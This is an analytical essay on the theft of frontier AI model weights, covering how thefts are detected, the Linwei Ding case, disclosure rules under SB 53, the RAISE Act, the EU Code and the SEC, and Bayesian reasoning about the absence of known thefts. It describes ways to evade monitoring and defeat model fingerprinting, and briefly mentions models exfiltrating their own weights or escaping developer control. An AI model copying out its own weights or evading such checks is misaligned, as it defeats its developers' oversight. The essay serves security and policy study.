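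4. A thief can reach the closed copy. The leak does not supply this. Whether llamanon was an approved researcher or got the files from one, access probably began with an application form, and a closed model has no such form.
5. The thief can get the files out unnoticed. The leak does not supply this. LLaMA-65B takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Meta wanted recipients to download it. A well-run closed lab watches for large transfers.
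6. The thief can run what they took. The harms people fear need a working model. The leak does not supply this either, because LLaMA's architecture was public.

The conclusion may well be true, and RAND's experts had other reasons to take it seriously, including break-ins at intelligence agencies and at Google and Microsoft. But someone who believes it because of the LLaMA leak has assumed premises 3 to 6.

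Other leaks fill some of the gaps. The NovelAI leak supports a version of premise 4, because intruders reached a model that its owner, Anlatan, meant to keep, though Anlatan is a small company. The Miqu leak shows that a partner's employee can leak a model, whether or not that counts as theft. The Llama 3.1 405B leak shows that somebody can pass on a near-frontier model before anyone stops them. These cases can't be combined to support the whole argument, because the premises have to be true of the same copy of the same model. An intruder who can enter Anlatan's repositories can't necessarily enter OpenAI's, and the person who uploaded Llama 3.1 405B may have received the files from Meta.

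## How a theft would be noticed, and which thefts would not be

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer. That is reassuring only to the extent that someone would notice such a theft. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the first sign has to come from the thief's behaviour, traces in a computer system, or someone who knows about the theft and talks. The table sorts these signs into five routes to detection.

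| How the theft comes to notice | Thefts this tends to catch | Thefts this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The thief publishes the copy or demands money | Thefts for fame, protest or ransom | Thefts whose value depends on secrecy |
| The owner's monitoring raises an alarm | Big or clumsy transfers; logins from odd places | Copying by people whose job is to read the files; routes that nobody logs |
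| A partner, security firm or government warns the owner | Campaigns with many victims | Operations against a single target |
| The thief's own product gives the theft away | Public release of a lightly altered copy | Private, military or research use |
| A defector or a prosecution reveals it | Thefts that many people know about, or whose suspect is within reach of a court | Thefts known to a small, loyal group abroad |

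### Thieves who make themselves known

A theft is easiest to notice when the stolen weights are published. Outsiders know about all five leaks on the list because of publication, and when the model is popular, they notice within hours or days.

Extortion is more private. A thief who wants a ransom has to tell the owner and prove that the files are real, but neither has to tell anyone else. A spy has no reason to tell even the owner. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, carried out in 2025. The victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases.

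### What the owner's monitoring catches

Companies are getting better at spotting intruders themselves. In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence, up from 43% the year before.

Investigators call the time between an attacker's entry and its discovery the dwell time. The median across Mandiant's cases was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. That figure includes both espionage and ransomware, and ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, who get hired as remote staff under false identities and so begin as insiders. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders back into a network, averaged 393 days.

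Part of the reason is where these intruders hide. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, describes espionage groups settling into routers and virtual private network devices, which usually cannot run detection software and have so little storage that investigators find few traces on them. Mandiant also saw attackers copy whole virtual disks from the underlying storage system without logging in to the machine that used them, so an alarm on that machine would not have gone off. These attackers wanted databases of user accounts, but a disk holding weights could be copied the same way.

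Even the long dwell times are probably underestimates, because Mandiant can only time intrusions that somebody found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spies enter 100 companies and 40 of the intrusions are never discovered. The published median is about the 30th shortest of the other 60 dwell times. The median for all 100 is about the 50th shortest, because that is how long it takes for half the victims to find out. If more than half the intrusions are never discovered, the true median isn't a finite number.

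A lab might also learn that someone had been inside its network for a year and still be unable to tell whether they took the weights. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days. In a BRICKSTORM case of average length, such a company would have lost the logs from roughly the first 300 days by the time it started looking, including any record of how the attacker got in. Some intruders also delete logs.

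A record of who read the weight files may not help much in detecting a theft, because servers read them every time they start another copy of the model. A theft is more likely to be noticed from the outgoing transfer, although compressing the weights can make the transfer smaller and harder to notice.

### Nineteen months at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole files about the company's AI chips and data centres, shows how long an insider's theft went unnoticed at a company with money and expertise to spend on security. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged employees' file transfers and ran data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving the network. Google's systems also raised an alert when someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, and the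 company limited network access for staff travelling to China.

Ding's job gave him legitimate access to confidential files. He copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, its announcement of the original charges, the Department of Justice said that this got him past the data loss prevention system.

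| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal account | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload of this series, which came to more than 1,000 files | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches his own start-up to investors in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second account, while in China | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about the new upload | 566 |
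| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the pitch, searches his history and finds the first series | 587 |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him | 654 |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts | 1,349 |

Google's monitoring caught Ding's December upload within six days, but it had missed the thousand files he took earlier. Ding told the investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. He did not mention those earlier files or his two Chinese companies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, so the download came after the signed statement.

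Google discovered the main theft after it heard the news from Beijing and went back through Ding's network activity. The logs still held the early uploads, but for 19 months nobody had a reason to look. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, the search would have reached back to about the end of September 2023 and missed the first series, which had ended almost five months earlier.

The trial judge called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding also needed publicity, because a founder looking for investors has to say publicly what he can build. An insider copying for an intelligence service would not need publicity.

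The case is only partly comparable to a theft of weights. Ding took chip designs, software for running data centres and details of a network card, and the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment do not include model weights. A thousand PDFs are also far smaller than terabytes of weights, and Google's systems might well have caught the larger transfer sooner. So 587 days is a poor estimate of how long the theft of a model would go unnoticed, but the case is good evidence that a company can hold a complete record of an insider's copying and not read it for a year and a half.

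### Warnings from outside

Victims first learned of the intrusion from an outsider in 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, down from 43% in 2024. The warning might come from a cloud provider that sees strange traffic or an intelligence agency that sees stolen files on a foreign network.

The warning might also come from another victim. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into updates for a widely used program. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed it and that the attackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments. The attackers had access for about 14 months before FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, found the backdoor and alerted everyone else.

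The SolarWinds attack was discovered partly because it had so many victims. If each of 200 victims has an independent 2% chance of noticing an intruder, the chance that at least one of them does is about 98%. A spy who broke into a single lab, with tools used nowhere else, would face only a 2% chance of being noticed. Nevo said that even after SolarWinds was exposed, outsiders did not fully know what the attackers had copied.

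Much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from reports that security firms publish, and these reports are a skewed sample. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed an attack on civil society, such as campaign groups, dissidents and journalists, and it was the main subject of just 22.

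The 13% would be unremarkable if civil society made up 13% of the targets, but nobody knows the true share. The researchers' closer look at APT28, a Russian military hacking group, is more convincing. An independent investigation of one APT28 campaign found that 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, nearly as many as the 24% in government. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society targets.

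Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay offer a commercial explanation. Firms publish free reports to advertise their paid services, so they prefer to write about unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims that resemble paying customers. Campaign groups can rarely afford those services.

A frontier lab is close to the ideal subject by these standards, because it is rich and famous and the attacker people worry about most is China. On this evidence alone, a lack of reports from security firms should be stronger evidence that no theft occurred at a leading lab than at a charity. But a lab that hires a security firm will normally expect the findings to stay private, and a theft through a bribed employee or a stolen password gives the firm no clever technique to publicize. The bias the study found applies more directly to the small contractors and hosting partners through which a thief might reach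 a lab, because few of them would make an impressive case study.

### "No rival model resembles ours"

At least one lab security official was apparently not worried about Chinese theft, because the lab had seen no model come out of China that resembled its own work. This account comes from an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies (The Washington Times, June 2024). Its founders, the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris, talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. Edouard Harris said one insider had described a conversation in which the official told an AI worker this.

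The story had passed through several people before it reached print, and Gladstone would not say which lab it concerned, so it is weak evidence about how labs in general think, especially now. The argument itself is still worth taking seriously because it is natural and partly right.

The absence of a look-alike is evidence against a theft only if a thief would already have put the model, or something made from it, where outsiders could try it, its origin would still be recognisable, and someone who knows the original would have examined it. If any of these conditions fails, the lab will see no look-alike whether or not its weights have been stolen.

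The conditions are most plausible for a company that steals a model to sell access to it, since such a company gains little from a model that customers cannot use. If the stolen model were far ahead of everything else in China, it would raise suspicion as soon as it appeared on a public leaderboard. So the official could reasonably have put less weight on the kind of theft where a competitor takes the model and launches it more or less unchanged. Even that competitor might wait until its own models had caught up enough to make the launch believable.

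Other uses of a stolen model would not change the leaderboard. An intelligence agency could run the model on its own machines to sort intercepted messages or look for software flaws, and the developer would not detect this by monitoring its API. An army could use the model for planning on a classified network. Foreign analysts would have trouble learning that such a system existed, let alone whose model it contained.

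Research use is even harder to detect from outside, because it can lead to a public product without revealing the theft. A laboratory with a stolen model could let its engineers use it as an assistant, or study how the model behaves to improve its own training. It could also distil the model in private, without the account bans and rate limits that API customers face. If people noticed that the resulting model resembled the stolen one, the obvious explanation would be distillation through the API, which American companies already accuse Chinese developers of doing on a large scale.

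Resemblance between two models therefore doesn't prove theft either. Even without distillation, two models may give similar answers because both trained on web pages full of the same chatbot's text. Treating that similarity as proof of theft would be much the same mistake as the official made in taking a lack of similarity as a sign of safety.

Jeremie Harris was right to object that a thief need not reveal what they stole. His brother went much further and told The Washington Times that American AI work is "being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example of stolen weights. The claim could be true even if no look-alike model has appeared, but it still needs evidence.

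### What fingerprinting can prove

If a suspicious model appears, technical tests called model fingerprinting can be much more reliable than a general impression of its answers. These tests come in two main forms.

One test compares the weights themselves. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A thief can rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so testers look for patterns that survive rearrangement. This comparison can distinguish a stolen copy from a distilled imitation.

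The other form needs only the model's answers. Before releasing or deploying a model, the developer trains it to give odd, specific replies to a few secret prompts, then later tries those prompts on the suspect model. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected reply to each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of three accidental matches is one in a billion. A model distilled from ordinary conversations would be unlikely to pick up the replies, because those conversations would not include the secret prompts. However, the developer must have trained the model on the prompts before the theft, and heavy retraining may erase the replies. A thief can also run the model behind a filter that blocks strange inputs.

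A match shows where a model came from, but not who took it or when. A watermark like the one in miqu can help identify whose copy leaked.

Fingerprinting can come close to proving a suspected theft, but it cannot find one that nobody suspects. Every version of the test needs access to the suspect model. Comparing weights requires the weights, which a thief with a closed product will not hand over, and secret prompts require at least the ability to query the model. Testing is even harder for outsiders who have no original for comparison, as was the case with miqu. If an intelligence agency ran a stolen model on private servers, outsiders could neither inspect its weights nor send it prompts.

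### Defectors and prosecutions

A person with inside knowledge can reveal a theft that left no technical trace. In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology, which exposed thefts that many of the victims had not noticed. Whether someone reveals a theft depends on how many people know about it, how loyal they are, and luck, and it may take years. Running a large stolen model takes engineers and a data centre, so a fairly large number of people might know about the theft, although most of them could do their jobs without being told where the model came from.

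Prosecutors rarely discover a theft themselves. In Ding's case, Google found the uploads in its own logs, and the FBI searched his home eight days later. A court case can give the public details it would otherwise never get, including nearly all the dates in the table above, but only if investigators can reach a suspect. They seized Ding's devices the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Hackers who work from an office in another country are much less likely to face trial.

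A trial may also prove a theft without proving the state's part in it. The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge ruled this way even though Ding had applied to a government talent programme and told it that he would help China's computing power reach an international level.

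Ding's theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

An insider who took weights could go through the same process. Reporters would then have a confirmed weight theft from a leading company, with a name and a date, but the public record would still contain no proven theft by a state.

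## From detection to publication: who must disclose a theft, and when

A company that discovers a theft of its weights can keep it out of the public record. Security staff tell the executives, who work out with their lawyers whether any law requires a report. If one does, the report often goes to an agency that must keep it confidential. Outsiders hear of the theft only if the company announces it, a law requires publication, or somebody who knows about it talks.

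### The intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The public learned of this in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident described it to the Times anonymously and said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, so by their account no weights were stolen.

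OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security.

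The reason about customers fits American data-breach laws, which mostly protect personal information. But it would also excuse silence about the theft of model weights, a much worse incident, because weights are not customer data. OpenAI's belief about the hacker may well have been correct, but the company gave no intelligence or law enforcement agency the chance to check it. An agency might have recognised the hacker's methods from other cases.

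Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such a theft. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. He alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times published the details.

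About 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the article, even though OpenAI had told its whole staff, then several hundred people. A weight theft known only to a few executives and security engineers could stay secret longer. But it would also be a much bigger story, which might tempt someone to talk sooner, and a single case can't show which effect is stronger.

### California and New York: only thefts that injure someone

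California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under this clause, a lab whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report the theft until it caused death or injury.

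Another clause could cover a few thefts that injure no one. It concerns harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes the loss of more than $1 billion in property through certain kinds of model behaviour, such as escaping the developer's control, or committing theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The property can be intangible, but a fall in the company's share price does not count. The law might therefore require a report if a model copied out its own weights and the loss was large enough, but probably not if a spy copied the same files.

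SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of the five leaked models reached that threshold. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Even when a theft is reportable, the public cannot read the report, because the law exempts it from California's public records act. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the first yearly report lists no weight thefts, it will show only that the office had reviewed no report of a theft that injured someone.

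SB 53 may have more effect through its ban on misleading statements. A developer may not make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a large developer (with annual revenue above $500 million) may not make one about its compliance with its own published safety framework. The framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights. A lab that knew of a theft would therefore take a legal risk by announcing that its safeguards had held, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the lab could still say nothing.

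The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes weight thefts that damage property. This definition mainly determines which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to assess or manage such incidents, and does not create a duty to report. If these employees reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a catastrophic danger, the section protects them when they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they tell a newspaper.

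New York came close to a broader duty. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, listed theft of weights as an incident in its own right, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. To count, the theft had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it did not have to have injured anyone. An earlier New York State Senate draft gave a developer 72 hours to report an incident to the state's homeland security division, but did not require anyone to publish the report.

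Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that largely adopted California's language. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes, and a rule that the 72 hours begin once there is a reasonable belief. They lost the wider definition, and the final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same death-or-injury test as SB 53.

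Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will be exempt from public disclosure. Anonymised yearly summaries begin in 2028. The office may add reporting or publication requirements, so New York might be able to restore a duty to report weight theft without a new law. Federal legislation could also override both states' rules, and Wiley Rein noted in April that the Trump administration was pushing for a single national law.

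### The European code: five days, in confidence

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to report weight theft specifically. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

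The Code's text, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", to the EU's AI Office. Exfiltration includes any transfer of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

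The Code's reporting requirement may not cover a theft that has done no further harm. The Code gives priority to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm to people's health, serious harm to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that copying a file does no serious harm to property when the owner still has the original. But the Code explicitly mentions weight exfiltration, and signatories are expected to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of managing risk, so a cautious company would report the theft.

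The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the information it receives confidential, and the Code does not require anyone to publish an account of an incident. EU officials could therefore know the details of a theft that the public has never heard about.

### What listed companies must tell investors

The only one of these rules that leads directly to publication comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. As adopted in July 2023, the rule requires a listed company to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Banking trade groups asked the SEC to repeal the rule in 2025.

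The rule covers unauthorised events that endanger the confidentiality of information on systems the company owns or uses, even if nobody is injured. That would include weights on a cloud provider's machines. Anthropic came under the rule by going public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already listed.

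The theft of Anthropic's leading model would very likely be material, since much of the company's value depends on selling access to something competitors do not have, but the theft of a retired model might not be. The company decides for itself whether an incident is material, and its notice need only describe the nature, scope and timing in general terms. "Unauthorised access to proprietary information" might satisfy the rule without revealing that the information was model weights.

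The rule has led to the disclosure of state espionage before. In January 2024, Microsoft filed a notice one week after detecting that hackers from Russian foreign intelligence had accessed executives' email, although it had not concluded that the incident was material.

The US Attorney General can postpone a notice that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and can be extended by another 30, then by a further 60 in extraordinary national security cases. After 120 days, the company needs a special order from the SEC to stay silent. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, and the Justice Department approved two delays. AT&T disclosed the theft in July, 84 days after learning of it.

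Anthropic's listing also provides a little evidence about past thefts. A company selling shares has to describe the important risks to its business, and investors can sue if it leaves out something material. According to Anthropic's filing, as quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), people using false identities have tried to get jobs there, but the quoted statement does not reveal whether any of them succeeded. Still, a company takes a legal risk if it describes something as a possibility when it knows it has happened. In 2024 Unisys, an IT company, paid the SEC $4 million over filings that called cyber risks hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. If Anthropic had known in November 2026 that someone had stolen its best model, leaving this out would have been legally dangerous. So the filing is some evidence that Anthropic knew of no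 such theft, but it is not evidence about thefts that Anthropic had failed to detect.

### Private sharing between developers

Competitors may hear of a theft before the public does. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that all six have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities (Meserole, 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, for instance through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

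These arrangements can improve security without adding anything to the public record. If one member finds that a thief got in through a flaw in a widely used program, the other five can fix that flaw in their own systems within days. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member can also choose to tell its competitors nothing. Developers outside the Forum, such as Mistral, do not get the Forum's warnings through this channel.

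Companies are willing to share information partly because it stays confidential. Meserole asked for clear guidance on when information that companies volunteer to government agencies could become public, and on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell each other. Still, private sharing may slightly raise the chance that a theft becomes public, because more people know about it and could tell a reporter.

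### A theft discovered six months late

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 (day 0) an American lab finds that somebody copied the weights of its current model on 1 August 2026. The lab is listed on a US stock exchange and has signed the EU Code. Its model is above the 10^26 threshold, and nobody has been injured. Its investigators take three weeks to establish what the thief took, and on day 21 the lab decides the theft is material.

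| Route | What the lab has to do | When an outsider could know |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Report to the AI Office by day 5, if the theft counts as a serious incident | No date; the report is confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, unless someone is injured | No date; after an injury, perhaps an anonymous total in January 2028, around day 334 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, unless someone is injured | The same |
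| SEC rule | Publish a notice by day 25 | Day 25, or day 145 with the full 120-day delay |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing; it may warn other members | No date |
| Someone talks to the press | Nothing | Any day; OpenAI's intrusion took about 15 months from the staff meeting |

The SEC rule is the only duty in the table that would make this lab's theft public. Disclosure would come 209 days after the theft, or 329 days after it with the full delay. A weight theft from early 2026 could therefore have been discovered in the autumn, handled lawfully, and still be secret in December.

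With small changes, the example would have no public disclosure date. If the lab is privately owned, or decides that the theft is not material, it owes investors no notice. There may also be no public date if the lab can tell from its surviving logs that someone broke in, but not whether they took the weights. The EU Code would still call for a report on a reasonable suspicion, but the SEC's four days begin only when the company concludes that the incident is material, which may be hard to do without evidence of what the intruder took.

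### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

There are good reasons not to announce a theft immediately. The intruder may still be in the network and could hide or destroy evidence if they learn they have been discovered. Other attackers could use the same flaw before the lab fixes it. Publicity can also help a suspect escape. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, might have left for Beijing before agents reached him if the company had announced his theft early. California's legislature kept incident reports confidential for similar reasons, finding that disclosure could endanger the public or hamper the response.

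Most of these reasons weaken within months, as the lab fixes the flaw and investigators secure the evidence. Counter-intelligence is an exception, because an agency may want to spend years watching or misleading a foreign service that believes nobody has noticed it. The SEC rule reflects this difference fairly well, because its delays are temporary and someone outside the company has to approve them. California's exemption has no end date, so a report stays exempt even after it is no longer sensitive.

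Outsiders have to judge the labs by the failures they can see. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion essay from 2026, concludes that Anthropic's basic security is poor, citing the exposed source code, the exposed internal documents and the unauthorised access to its Mythos model that came to light that spring. Those incidents are evidence of carelessness, but strangers can find exposed code and documents much more easily than they can find a copied weight file. A competitor that had no such public incidents but had lost its weights in an undisclosed theft would look more secure in the same comparison.

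If only some companies disclose intrusions, a lab that invests in detection and publishes what it finds will seem less secure than one that does not look. Yearly totals without company names would reduce this effect, though with so few frontier developers, reporters could often guess which one was meant. California and New York are about to produce such totals. They would be far more useful to outsiders if they included every known theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

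## Calculating how much the absence of a known theft should change a belief

As of 6 December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights from its developer. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would have been to hear of a theft. Probability theory gives an exact formula for this, but its inputs are guesses. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

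The probability that a theft has happened and the probability that a lab's protection is strong need separate calculations. A badly protected lab may have lost nothing because nobody tried to steal from it, so the absence of a theft can be almost no evidence of strong protection.

### Whether a theft has happened

Stephens (2011) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence when somebody has looked, contrary to the popular slogan. A bear visiting a snow-covered cabin would probably leave tracks, so a search that finds none makes a recent visit less likely. Someone who never looks learns nothing, because they would see no tracks either way.

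Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change. Let p be the prior probability of a theft, meaning the probability before anyone takes the silence into account. Let d be the surfacing probability, the chance that a theft, if it happened, would be publicly known by now. Silence can come about in two ways. Either a theft happened and has not surfaced, which has probability p(1 − d), or no theft happened, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of a theft after silence is the first divided by the sum of both:

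p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If there are 1,000 labs and the prior is 30%, thieves have robbed 300 of them. If d, the chance that a theft becomes public, is 90%, then 270 of the thefts are public. Of the 730 labs with no known theft, 30 were robbed, or about 4%. If d is 20%, only 60 thefts are public, and 240 of the remaining 940 labs were robbed, or about 26%. If d is 5%, 285 of the remaining 985 labs were robbed, or about 29%.

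| Prior probability of a theft | After silence, d = 90% | After silence, d = 20% | After silence, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 25.5% | 28.9% |
| 70% | 18.9% | 65.1% | 68.9% |

In the last column, people end up almost exactly where they started, whether they thought a theft likely or unlikely. The absence of a known theft would lower a 30% belief to 15% only if d were about 59%. For a covert theft by a state, d is probably much lower, because known espionage cases had long dwell times and labs are free to stay quiet.

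Stephens also describes a case in which the search provides no evidence. If a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, their absence is equally likely with or without a bear. A thief who deletes the logs hides a theft in the same way. If the thief always succeeds in hiding it and nobody talks, d is zero and the formula returns the prior unchanged. But with any d above zero, the absence of a known theft is some evidence that none occurred. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, where he writes that when a cause only occasionally leaves signs, a missing sign is still evidence of absence, though very weak.

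People can easily count the absence of a known theft twice. Many who would put the chance of a theft at 30% already knew that no theft was public when they chose that figure. If they then apply the formula with a d of 50%, they get about 18%, but the drop comes from using the same fact again. The prior has to come from other considerations, such as how attractive the weights are and how hard they are to reach.

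In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to treating missing evidence purely as a question of probability. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have a high chance of finding any particular trace, but Brewer argues that they can still use a missing trace productively because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems right as a description of research, and it fits weight theft quite well. An outsider who wonders why the public record shows no theft can ask how long a lab keeps its logs or how many people can read the weights. But having a reason to investigate does not make the absence of a known theft more reassuring in the meantime.

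### Whether protection is strong

The second question requires splitting p, the probability of a theft in the first calculation, into two factors. Let a be the chance that a capable attacker tries to steal the weights, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds, so p = a × s. The probability of a publicly known theft is then a × s × d, and the probability of no publicly known theft is 1 − asd.

Strong protection means a low s. Suppose an attempt succeeds 80% of the time against weak protection and 5% of the time against strong protection. The likelihood ratio is the probability of no known theft under strong protection divided by the same probability under weak protection. A ratio of 1 would mean that the absence of a known theft was not evidence either way. The last column of the table shows the updated belief of someone who began by thinking strong and weak protection equally likely.

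| Attempt (a) | Surfacing (d) | Silence if weak | Silence if strong | Likelihood ratio | Belief in strong protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.0% | 99.8% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 35.2% | 96.0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 92.8% | 99.6% | 1.07 | 52% |

If there is an even chance of an attempt and a one-in-ten chance that a theft would become public, both strongly and weakly protected labs would probably have no known theft, so its absence raises belief in strong protection by only one percentage point. About 26 independent periods like this would provide as much evidence as a single period without a known theft in which a and d were both 0.9. Even with those higher values, belief should rise only to 73%, because a weakly protected lab would still have a clean record about a third of the time.

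In the last row, nearly every theft would surface, but an attempt is unlikely. The absence of a known theft lowers the probability that one has happened from about 4.3%, averaged over weak and strong protection, to about 0.4%. Someone who accepts these assumptions can be almost certain that nobody has stolen the weights and still have hardly any idea whether the lab could stop a thief.

So the evidence about protection depends heavily on a, which depends on what a thief could gain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, for instance, Banerjee doubts that an attacker would profit from selling public access to a stolen model. If he is right and commercial thieves mostly stay away, outsiders can learn less from a clean record about how well a lab would resist such thieves.

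### When silence points to the weaker lab

So far d has been the same for both labs, but a lab that protects its weights badly may also be bad at noticing thefts. Suppose the weaker lab has an s of 0.8 and a d of 0.05, the stronger lab has an s of 0.2 and a d of 0.5, and each faces a 0.5 chance of an attempted theft. The probability of no known theft is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.98 for the weaker lab and 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.95 for the stronger one.

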